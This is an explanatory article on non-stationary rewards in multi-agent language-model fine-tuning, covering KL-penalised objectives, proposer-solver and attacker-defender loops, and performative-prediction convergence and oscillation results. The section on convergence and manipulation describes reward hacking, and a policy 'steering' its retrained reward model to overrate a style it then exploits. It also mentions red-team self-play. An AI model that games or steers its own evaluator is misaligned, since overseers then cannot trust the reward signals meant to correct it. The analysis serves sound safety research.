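# Moving reward targets in multi-agent fine-tuning and their stability

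## What is a moving reward target?

A moving reward target is a reward whose value for the same output changes because another learner has changed. Such rewards are common in the fine-tuning of large language models, where developers adjust a model that already predicts text well towards some goal, such as correct mathematics or safe answers. In the simplest case, a program compares each answer with a known solution, so the same answer always gets the same score. In many recent systems, the score instead comes from or depends on a second model that is also being trained. This second model may be a learned judge, an opponent, a team-mate, or a student for whom the first model writes exercises. Researchers in multi-agent learning call the resulting difficulty non-stationarity.

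### Fine-tuning against a fixed reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores the response. It can come from a program that runs tests or checks a final answer, or from a *reward model*, a separate network that learns from human comparisons which responses people prefer. Training against a reward model of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

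The policy writes several responses, the reward scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters slightly. In *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training, Lambert treats the update as a product of two factors. The gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ gives the direction to move the parameters to make the response more probable, and a single number measures how good the response was. Usually that number is the reward minus a baseline, such as the batch average. A response that scores 0.6 therefore becomes more likely if its batch averages 0.4, and less likely if its batch averages 0.8.

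Without some anchor, Lambert warns, the policy can drift to degenerate or repetitive text that happens to score well. The usual anchor is a *KL penalty* of strength $\tau$, a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. (Many papers write $\beta$ or $\eta$ for $\tau$.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures by how much $\log \pi$ exceeds $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ on average over the policy's own outputs. With a fixed reward the whole objective is

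$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

As long as $\tau$ is above zero, each prompt has exactly one best policy. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising model outputs, gives a short proof from the strict concavity of the objective. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

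where $\propto$ means "proportional to": one rescaling per prompt makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2. At $\tau = 0.5$ the best policy chooses A with probability 0.80. At $\tau = 0.1$ it chooses A with probability 0.999.

The formula ranges over all possible distributions, but a real network can express only some of them, and gradient training may not find the best of those. A bigger gap between the mathematics and current practice is that many developers now set $\tau$ to zero. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the makers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. His own group left the penalty out for a terminal-using agent after finding that a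 small one made collapses milder but lowered the agent's reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several more works that report better performance without it. At $\tau = 0$ any mixture of top-scoring responses is optimal, so the optimum is no longer guaranteed to be unique, and theorems that require the penalty stop applying. Most of these recipes, though, score responses against checkable answers. Lambert still calls the penalty critical when the reward is a learned model, which is also when the reward is most likely to move.

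### A reward that depends on a second learner

Now let the score depend on $\phi_t$, the parameters at time $t$ of another network that is also learning:

$$J(\pi, \phi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y;\phi_t) \,\right] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses an objective of this form for RLHF in which developers periodically retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. The solution above still applies between retrainings, but each retraining changes the problem and its solution.

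Reward targets move in systems where one model, the *proposer*, writes tasks and another, the *solver*, attempts them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver gets a coding puzzle right one time in ten, the proposer's reward for that puzzle is 0.9. Once training raises the solver's success rate to eight in ten, the reward for the same puzzle falls to 0.2, even though the reward rule hasn't changed. A single network plays both roles in this system, so the proposer shares its parameters with the solver whose learning changes its reward.

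*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two separate models and gives each question a reward of $1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac12|$, where $p$ is the share of the solver's sampled answers that match its most common answer. Before a deduction for near-duplicate questions, the reward is 0.4 if two of ten answers match, reaches its maximum of 1 if five match, and falls to 0.2 if nine match. A question's reward can therefore rise and then fall as the solver's answers become more consistent. Because $p$ measures agreement, a solver that grows confident in a wrong answer changes the reward as much as one that learns the right answer.

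The effect on the policy depends on $\tau$. Suppose the rewards of tasks A and B from the earlier example swap, so that A falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and B rises from 0.2 to 0.9. At $\tau = 0.5$, the best probability for A drops from 0.80 to 0.20. At $\tau = 0.1$, it drops from 0.999 to 0.001. With a weak penalty, the optimum can therefore move across almost the whole range each time the other learner changes. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) write out this dependence on the other learner for task-setting, with the solver's current parameters inside the exponential. They conclude that it may not be worth training a proposer to track the moving optimum. Instead, they keep the task-writing model frozen and use the solver's scores to select among its tasks.

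Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) state in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the environment stay fixed, because the other agents have updated. They add that this invalidates the convergence guarantees of ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. A training run may still converge without those guarantees.

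### Moving scores and moving inputs

A change in the reward function is different from a change in the inputs on which training evaluates it. Retraining a reward model changes the function, so the same prompt and response get a different score. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models that take turns adding messages to a shared text and receive one team reward. When one model updates, the others read different text from then on, but the rule that scores the team stays the same.

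The two kinds of movement affect old data differently. If the reward function has changed, the stored responses are still usable but must be scored again. If the inputs have changed, the scores are still right, but they apply to situations the model no longer encounters. Training then needs fresh samples, which Xie and colleagues collect after every agent's update.

Outdated scores can harm learning even when only a small part of the reward changes. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents that receive a shaping bonus, an extra reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the bonus is fixed. When the bonus varied over time, this guarantee failed and the leftover terms biased learning, even though the bonus was only about 5% as large as the main reward. The problem arises in learners that replay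 stored experience, because they keep the old bonus values and lack the quantities needed to recompute them. Much language-model fine-tuning uses fresh samples and is less exposed to this problem, but it can affect any pipeline that reuses cached outputs.

The kind of movement a learner faces can also depend on its role. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, a defender answers, and a judge that does not learn scores the exchange. Only the inputs move for the defender, because new kinds of prompt keep arriving. The attacker faces a moving reward, because the score for a prompt depends on how the defender currently replies, and a prompt that worked early in training may earn nothing later. Teammates also face moving rewards, since the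 value of one agent's message depends on what the others do with it.

### Four training loops

Four loops of this sort recur in work on language models.

| Loop | Who learns | What moves | Do interests oppose or agree? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reward model | The policy, and the reward model that scores it | The score of a given response | Partly opposed: they clash wherever the reward model overrates a response | Gauthier and colleagues |
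| Proposer and solver | The task-writer and the task-solver | For the proposer, the pay for a given task; for the solver, the tasks | Mixed | Zhao and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| Attacker and defender | Both sides | For the attacker, the pay for a given prompt; for the defender, the prompts | Opposed | Liu and colleagues |
| Team with one reward | All members, together or in turn | The text each member reads, and what the others do with its messages | Agree | Xie and colleagues |

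If we ignore the various penalties and treat the solver's success rate as its reward, the two rewards under the *Absolute Zero* rule sum to one whenever the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so each model gains only what the other loses. The exception is that the proposer gets zero for unsolvable tasks, which removes the incentive to write them. Under the *R-Zero* rule, a rise in $p$ increases both models' rewards while fewer than half of the solver's answers match. Above one half, it raises the solver's reward and lowers the proposer's, so the models share an interest in hard questions but conflict over easy ones.

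The other labels are approximations too. Liu and colleagues set the attacker's reward for a harmful reply at exactly minus the defender's, but they add bonuses for correct formatting and, for the attacker, for keeping the intent of the original request. These bonuses are not part of the zero-sum reward. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against a collection of defenders, which is no longer a two-player game. A shared reward does not make team-mates' objectives identical either. *Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained two copies of a model on the sum of their rewards, but it also applied a KL penalty to keep the models near their starting point, and the penalty on each copy's own drift is not part of the shared sum.

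### Terms from game theory

A *best response* is the policy that scores highest when the other learners' policies are fixed. If an opponent always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper. With a KL penalty, the best response is given by the exponential formula from earlier, and it keeps some probability on the other moves.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time, and neither can gain by changing alone. The definition doesn't guarantee that the outcome is good or that any learning process will find it.

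In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain equals the other's loss. If the judge gives the defender +0.6 for a reply, the attacker gets −0.6.

A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when a leader commits first, anticipating the follower's best response. *MAGIC* (2026) treats red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults, as a sequential game of this kind, in which the attacker picks a prompt and the defender sees it before replying. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower, because retraining fits the reward model to the policy's outputs.

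The result can depend on whether the policy or the reward model commits first. Suppose a policy can write padded or plain answers, and retraining can make the reward model strict or lenient. Padded answers score 2 under the strict model and 4 under the lenient one, while plain answers score 1 and 3. Retraining produces whichever model is more accurate on the policy's answers, which is the strict model for padded answers and the lenient model for plain ones. A policy that takes the reward model as given will pad, because padding scores one point more under either model. Retraining then produces the strict model, and the pair settles at a Nash equilibrium where the policy scores 2. If the policy instead commits to plain answers, retraining produces the lenient model and the policy scores 3.

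A *no-regret learner* is one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If an opponent plays rock 50 times in every hundred rounds, paper 30 times and scissors 20, always playing paper would win 50 rounds and lose 20. Over a long match, a no-regret learner does about that well or better, though its moves may never settle down.

### Convergence, oscillation and reward for manipulation

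A run *converges* when the updates shrink toward zero and the policies approach fixed ones. It *oscillates* when the policies keep returning close to earlier versions of themselves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one player favours rock, the other shifts to paper, which makes scissors attractive and then rock again. Each update improves a policy against its current opponent, but the improvements don't accumulate. In an oscillating run, the *last iterate*, which is the final policy, can differ greatly from the *average iterate*, which is the mixture of all the policies along the way. Over a full cycle, the average may be close to one third of each move even though every individual policy favours some moves over others.

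*Reward for manipulation* occurs when training gives a learner more reward for *steering*, which means choosing outputs for their effect on how another learner will change and not only for their immediate reward. The policy that wrote plain answers to get a lenient reward model was steering, though harmlessly. A worse case would be a policy whose outputs lead the next reward model to overrate some style, and which then earns more reward by using that style. Ordinary reward hacking exploits errors that the scorer already has. Neither steering nor reward hacking requires anything like intent, only that the updates favour the behaviour. A run can converge on steering, because steering is defined by the source of the reward and not by the path of the run.

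Developers do not always want convergence. When a proposer sets tasks for a solver, the two are supposed to keep progressing to harder tasks, and a standstill may mean that the solver has stopped learning.

A run can also converge to a bad policy. Suppose two styles of answer are equally likely under the reference policy. Style A is worth 0.6 to users and style B is worth 0.8, but the reward model scores A correctly and B at 0.2. With $\tau = 0.05$, the best policy under these scores writes B about three times in 10,000. A retraining batch of 1,000 outputs will then contain no B roughly seven times in ten, and a single example may not be enough to correct the score. The reward model is accurate on nearly all the outputs used to retrain it, and the policy is optimal for that reward model. Neither changes, and almost every user gets the worse style. This is close to performative stability,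 a term from the theory of performative prediction for a point where retraining returns the same model.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this happens regularly, with policies and evaluators "often converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". The two studies they cite there are limited support for "often", and one of them also found that repeatedly retraining the reward model can slow over-optimisation. But the example holds however common the problem is. Neither learner's own training curve would reveal it, so detecting it takes a measurement from outside the loop, such as human ratings of answers that the policy has almost stopped writing.

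## When does retraining on a target you have moved settle down?

Performative prediction is the theory of models whose use changes the data they predict. For example, a navigation app predicts the fastest road home from a concert, thousands of drivers follow the prediction, and the road jams. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, use an example like this to show that predictions can go wrong even when nobody games the model. The usual remedy is to retrain on the newest data, but each new model shifts the data again, so the retraining may never end. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out conditions under which it does end.

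### Stable points and optimal points

Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that appears once developers deploy that model. The function $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$ is the *distribution map*. An example $z$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ can contain an input, an outcome or both, so the map can describe changes in both inputs and scores. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on example $z$. In each round, the developers deploy the current model $\theta_t$, observe $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$, and retrain from scratch to get $\theta_{t+1}$, the model with the lowest expected loss on that distribution.

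Perdomo and colleagues call this *repeated risk minimisation*. A *performatively stable point* is a model that this procedure returns unchanged because it is already optimal on the data its own deployment produces. A *performatively optimal point* minimises the *performative risk*, $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$, where $\theta$ appears twice because the model affects both the loss and the data. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that stable points correspond to Nash equilibria and optimal points to Stackelberg equilibria.

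In a simple example, a model predicts the flip of a biased coin. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the model gives heads a probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon\theta$ is the bias that the prediction adds. Under squared loss, the best parameter for the current coin equals its total bias, so retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$.

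With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. The distance to that point falls to a fifth of its previous value each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. The performative optimum is higher, at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon) \approx 0.333$.

When $X = +1$, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 0.83, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Although the optimal model is overconfident, its loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its more extreme prediction steers the coin further towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Developers who started at the optimum and retrained would get a parameter value of 0.267 in the next round and drift back towards 0.25.

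The gap is small here, but it can be as large as the problem allows. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention worst cases in which stable solutions maximise the performative risk. To build such a case, let $\theta$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, let the loss be $\tfrac12\theta^2 - \theta z$, and let the data always equal $z = 0.8\,\theta$. The best model for fixed data is $\theta = z$, so retraining from 0.5 gives 0.4, then 0.32, approaching zero. The performative risk is $-0.3\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. Each round of retraining therefore makes the deployed model worse, and the run converges to the worst model available.

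An optimal point is also harder to recognise, because certifying it requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a stable point can be certified by checking a single model against the data it produces.

### Why weak feedback converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues rests on three assumptions:

- The loss is *$\gamma$-strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards in $\theta$ at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$.
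- The loss is *$\beta$-smooth*, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
- The distribution map is *$\varepsilon$-sensitive*, which means that two models a distance $d$ apart produce data distributions at most $\varepsilon d$ apart.

The last distance is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average shift that turns one distribution into the other. Under these assumptions, if $G(\theta)$ is the model that retraining returns after $\theta$,

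$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, \|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the factor $\rho = \varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below one, and retraining converges to a unique stable point from any start.

The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so at any given parameter setting the average gradients under the two datasets differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Leaving aside the edges of the parameter space, the model that is best for the second dataset has zero gradient on that dataset, so its gradient on the first is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance from a minimum, so the minimum for the first dataset is at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ away. One round of retraining therefore multiplies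 the distance between any two models by at most $\rho = \beta\varepsilon/\gamma$. When $\rho < 1$, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that retraining has exactly one fixed point and that repeated retraining converges to it.

Convergence is faster the further $\rho$ is below one. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes five rounds at $\rho = 0.2$ but nearly 700 at $\rho = 0.99$. The same paper shows that stable and optimal points lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The bound is useful only when the feedback is weak. In the example that converged to the worst model, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the bound is 1.6 on an interval of length 2.

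Perdomo and colleagues give two counterexamples in which retraining fails to converge. In one, the loss is $(y - \theta)^2$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y$ is 0 if $\theta \ge \tfrac12$ and 1 otherwise. Each retraining sets $\theta$ to the last outcome, which flips the next one, so $\theta$ alternates between 1 and 0 forever, with a loss of 1 every round. No stable point exists because the outcome jumps at $\theta = \tfrac12$. The performative optimum is $\theta = \tfrac12$, with a loss of 0.25.

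In the other example, the outcome changes continuously with $\theta$, and the feedback can be arbitrarily weak. The loss is $\beta y\theta$ with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the outcome is $y = \varepsilon\theta$. If the current $\theta$ is slightly positive, so is $y$, and the loss is lowest at $\theta = -1$. Moving there makes $y$ negative, so the loss is then lowest at $\theta = +1$. Zero is a stable point, but retraining alternates between the two extremes unless it starts exactly at zero. This happens because the loss is not strongly convex. It is linear in $\theta$ and has no curvature, so a tiny change in the data can move its minimum from one end of the range to the other.

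This second case is close to fine-tuning without a KL penalty. Expected reward is linear in the policy's output probabilities, so a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can move all the probability from one response to the other.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants. They took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset and let applicants adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Each applicant moved from $x$ to $x - \varepsilon\theta$ on those features, so $\varepsilon$ set the strength of the reaction. The bank then retrained a logistic regression on the adjusted records. Retraining converged in a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small but failed to converge when it was large. In a version with only two features, a plot of the parameters showed them oscillating when $\varepsilon$ was large.

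The simulation results agree with the theorem but hardly test its threshold. Based on the paper's constants, the threshold was at most about 0.027, and only one of the tested values of $\varepsilon$, 0.01, was below it. The researchers also ran a version that takes one gradient step per round, for which they had proved convergence under a stricter condition. None of the tested values met that condition, yet the runs with small $\varepsilon$ converged. The proofs therefore guarantee convergence only within these thresholds, but training may remain stable well beyond them. The researchers also chose the formula for the reaction, which meets the sensitivity assumption by construction.

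Fine-tuning a language model breaks these assumptions. The loss of a large network is not convex in its parameters. The environment's response to the model can jump, or nearly jump, as the proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* does when the solver goes from never solving a puzzle to solving it occasionally. The basic theory also assumes the environment has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. But a reward model that continues training from its previous weights has memory, because its scores depend on earlier policies as well as the current one.

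### A KL penalty as the source of contraction

We can avoid the non-convexity of networks by treating the policy as a list of probabilities, one for each response, instead of as network parameters. The argument below is an original derivation in the style of Perdomo and colleagues, not a published theorem about language models. It covers a single prompt and a learner that finds the exact best response in each round.

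Let $\pi$ be the best policy under reward $r$, and $\pi'$ the best policy under reward $r'$, with the same reference policy and the same penalty strength $\tau$. The exponential formula for the best policy implies that, under reward $r$, any other policy $q$ falls short of $\pi$ by exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. Apply this to $\pi'$ under reward $r$ and to $\pi$ under reward $r'$, and add the two shortfalls:

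$$\sum_y \big(r(y) - r'(y)\big)\big(\pi(y) - \pi'(y)\big) \;=\; \tau\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi') + \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\big].$$

Let $\|\pi - \pi'\|_1$ be the total absolute change in probability, and let $\|r - r'\|_\infty$ be the largest change in any response's reward. The left side is at most the product of the two. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound, each KL term is at least half the square of $\|\pi - \pi'\|_1$. Dividing through leaves

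$$\|\pi - \pi'\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}\, \|r - r'\|_\infty .$$

So the best policy moves by at most $1/\tau$ times the change in reward. Suppose the other learner's reaction to the policy changes rewards by at most $L$ per unit of change in the policy. Each round then multiplies the distance between any two policies by at most $L/\tau$, so if $L < \tau$, the loop contracts to a single stable policy. The penalty strength $\tau$ corresponds to $\gamma$, and the reward's responsiveness $L$ corresponds to $\varepsilon$. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the original contraction proof also works for non-Euclidean distances, which is the kind of extension that probabilities need.

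In a small example of the threshold, a prompt has two responses, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference policy. A retrained judge gives a lower reward to whichever response has become more common. If the policy produces A with probability $p$, A's reward is $0.4\,(\tfrac12 - p)$ and B's is the negative of that. Moving $p$ by 0.1 changes the policy by 0.2 in total, since B's probability moves too, and changes each reward by 0.04. So $L$ is 0.2, and the guarantee requires $\tau$ above 0.2. Both runs in the table start at $p = 0.6$.

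| Round | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.503 | 0.969 |
| Later | settles at 0.5 | alternates between about 0.02 and 0.98 |

The judge follows the same rule in both columns, and both have a stable policy at 0.5. Under the weak penalty, however, each best response overshoots 0.5 by more than the last, until the policy nears the ends of its range.

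With many prompts, the argument still holds if one takes the largest change over prompts on both sides. Developers could partly test the condition by scoring a fixed set of outputs with the old and new reward models and dividing the largest change in score by the change in the policy. A shift common to all outputs doesn't count, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. A result above $\tau$ would show that the guarantee does not apply, but a result below $\tau$ would prove little, because the bound has to hold between all pairs of policies and for all outputs, including those that the policy almost never writes. Retraining data constrain a reward model least on these rare outputs, and at $\tau = 0.05$, a stray increase of 0.5 in one response's score multiplies its odds against the others by about 22,000.

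Developers could always make retraining converge by raising $\tau$, but the policy would then stay near the reference model and gain less from training. Anagnostides and colleagues make the general point that extra regularisation can remove the equilibria that made the problem worth solving. At $\tau = 0$, which many current recipes use, the bound is infinite. Those runs may still converge, but the bound can't explain why. The most plausible explanation is the size of the updates.

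### Several learners at once

In most loops of interest, two or more models learn together. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to any number of learners, each with its own loss and with data that depend on everyone's parameters. A *performatively stable equilibrium* is a set of models in which each is optimal on the data that the whole set produces.

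A stable equilibrium, where retraining stops, can differ from a Nash equilibrium of the full game. The gradient of a learner's true objective has two parts. The first is how its loss changes on the current data, and the second is the effect of its own parameters shifting that data. Retraining follows only the first part, so it stops where that part is zero, while a Nash equilibrium requires the sum to be zero. A learner at a stable equilibrium may therefore still gain by steering its own data.

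Repeated retraining converges if the squares of the learners' individual feedback strengths sum to less than one. A feedback strength that meets this condition with a few learners can fail it with many. At a strength of 0.4 each, six learners meet it ($6 \times 0.16 = 0.96$) and seven don't ($1.12$). For one exact gradient step per round, the convergence proof requires the combined strength $\rho$, the square root of that sum, to be below about 0.29. Real training uses noisy gradient steps, which provably make progress whenever $\rho$ is below one and the steps are small enough, up to an error that depends on the noise.

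All of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as a loop with two parameters illustrates. One learner has parameter $x$ and target $ay$, and the other has parameter $y$ and target $bx$. Each minimises the squared distance to its target, and the only stable equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. Neither learner affects its own target, so this is also the Nash equilibrium. Full retraining moves each learner all the way to its target. After two rounds, $x$ becomes $abx$, so full retraining converges only if $ab$ lies between $-1$ and $1$.

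When $a = 2$ and $b = -2$, $ab = -4$, and full retraining from $(1, 0)$ gives $(0, -2)$, $(-4, 0)$, $(0, 8)$ and $(16, 0)$. If each learner instead moves only 30% of the way to its target in each round, the path begins $(0.7, -0.6)$, $(0.13, -0.84)$, $(-0.41, -0.67)$ and spirals inward, getting about 8% closer to zero each round. For these values of $a$ and $b$, retraining converges if the learners move any fraction below 40% of the way.

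With $a = b = 1.1$, so that $ab = 1.21$, no step size makes retraining settle down, though smaller steps slow the divergence. From $(1, 1)$, each learner's target is 1.1. Full retraining moves the learners to $(1.1, 1.1)$, and a step of 0.3 moves them to $(1.03, 1.03)$.

Whether small steps settle depends on the direction in which the targets pull. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the state by $1 - \eta \pm \eta\sqrt{ab}$ along its two characteristic directions. When $ab$ is negative, the square root is imaginary and produces rotation, while the $1 - \eta$ term pulls the state inwards. Small steps then spiral inwards, but large steps overshoot along a tangent and move the state outwards. When $ab$ exceeds one, the square root also exceeds one, so the state moves outwards along one direction however small the step. The inward pull exists because each learner has a definite target of its own,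 and some zero-sum games lack this pull.

When $ab = -4$, one learner counters the other's moves, as with an attacker and a defender, and a lower learning rate can stabilise the loop. When $ab = 1.21$, each learner pushes the other further in the same direction. For example, a policy writes longer answers because the judge rewards length, and the judge rewards length more because long answers have become normal. A lower learning rate will not stabilise this loop, but a limit such as a maximum length will stop it. If both parameters are confined between $-1$ and $1$, the loop settles at $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ depending on where it starts, and this would look like convergence on a training curve.

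The linear counterexample, which alternates endlessly between $+1$ and $-1$ under full retraining, also converges with small steps. Each gradient step multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta\beta\varepsilon$, which shrinks it smoothly to zero if $\eta$ is small. Full retraining in every round is therefore harder to stabilize than the training most language models undergo, since developers usually take modest steps between changes of target. It is a closer match for pipelines that train a policy almost to completion before updating the reward model.

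### Beyond the threshold

If $\rho$ is above one and retraining fails, finding a stable point with another algorithm is also very hard in general. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a stable model, even approximately, is *PPAD-complete* once $\rho$ exceeds one by a small margin. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and the PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. They include finding Nash equilibria in games that are not zero-sum, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for them. The result holds even when the loss is a simple quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters.

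The reduction uses the loss $\tfrac12\|\theta - z\|^2$, for which retraining returns the average of the data, so a suitable distribution map can make retraining compute any function. If $T$ is a function whose fixed points are hard to find, the data average can be set to $(1-\lambda)\theta + \lambda T(\theta)$ for a small $\lambda$. Retraining then has exactly the same fixed points as $T$, but its output stays close to $\theta$, which brings $\rho$ down to just above one. Because each round moves only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to $T(\theta)$, detecting a false solution requires a finer measurement of stability. How far $\rho$ must exceed one for the problem to be hard therefore depends on the accuracy required. For an accuracy of 0.001, the problem is already hard at $\rho = 1.07$. Efficient algorithms still exist when $\rho$ is very close to one.

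The paper also proves a lower bound that doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about PPAD. An algorithm that learns about the problem only by retraining and observing the result can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of parameters. Both results concern worst cases, so they rule out a general method, but a particular fine-tuning loop may have structure that makes the problem easy.

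Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by replacing the single model with a *mixture* of several models, from which the developer draws one at random for each use. A mixture is stable if its average loss, with each model evaluated on the data it produces, is no higher than the loss of the best single model on all of that data pooled. They prove that if a no-regret learner produces models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, the uniform mixture of those models is stable up to an error equal to the learner's average regret. This holds for any distribution map, even one with jumps and arbitrarily strong feedback.

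The proof relies on the fact that a no-regret guarantee holds even if an adversary picks each round's loss after seeing the learner's choice, a property that can seem unnecessarily strong in other settings. Data that react to the deployed model are a mild form of such an adversary. The average loss along the run therefore approaches that of the best fixed choice on the same data, which is the definition of a stable mixture. The proof must also show that the sampled data represent the true distributions, and it can because the sampling errors average out.

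The alternating counterexample, with its jump at one half, illustrates the result. Suppose the developers retrain on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and the sequence converges to one half, which happens to be the performative optimum. The loss per round falls from 1 towards 0.25. Retraining on the whole history is a no-regret method for strongly convex losses, but retraining on the latest batch is not. An equal mixture of the two alternating models, 0 and 1, is not stable, because its loss is 1 on data where always predicting one half would give a loss of 0.25. So averaging over a cycle is not enough unless the learner that produced the cycle has low regret.

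Ordinary gradient descent with shrinking steps also has no regret when the loss is convex. With gradients and parameter range both scaled to one, the error after $T$ rounds is at most $1.5/\sqrt{T}$, so reaching an error of 0.01 takes at most 22,500 deployments. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number of deployments to roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$ for $d$ parameters and error $\delta$, and shows that for small errors no method can do much better in the worst case. This is far fewer deployments for a credit model with ten features, but more for a network with a billion parameters, because the gradient bound does not depend on $d$.

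The same paper shows that when $\rho \le 1$, averaging the parameters of the mixtures its algorithm finds gives a single stable model. This guarantee does not extend to $\rho > 1$.

| Setting | A single stable model | A stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex loss, $\rho < 1$ | Retraining finds it | No-regret learning finds one |
| Strongly convex loss, $\rho$ clearly above 1 | Exists, but PPAD-complete to find | No-regret learning finds one |
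| Convex loss, response with jumps | May not exist | No-regret learning finds one |
| Non-convex loss | May not exist | May not exist |

The last row matters most for neural networks. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss, $1 - (z - \theta)^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, for which every mixture is unstable by at least 1/4. Under this loss, a model does best when it is far from the data. If the data always land exactly on the deployed $\theta$, every model has the maximum loss of 1, and for any mixture one of the two end points would have done better by at least 1/4. A policy's training loss is convex in its output probabilities, because expected reward is linear and the KL penalty is convex. But training adjusts network weights, and there is no theorem showing that the usual optimisers have low regret over all the policies that a network can express.

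Even where the theorem applies, a stable mixture can have high loss, and a different model might have produced much easier data. The guarantee also doesn't cover the last iterate, which is the model that developers normally ship. The models in the mixture may keep cycling forever, in which case the guarantee holds only for someone who stores the checkpoints and picks one at random for each use.

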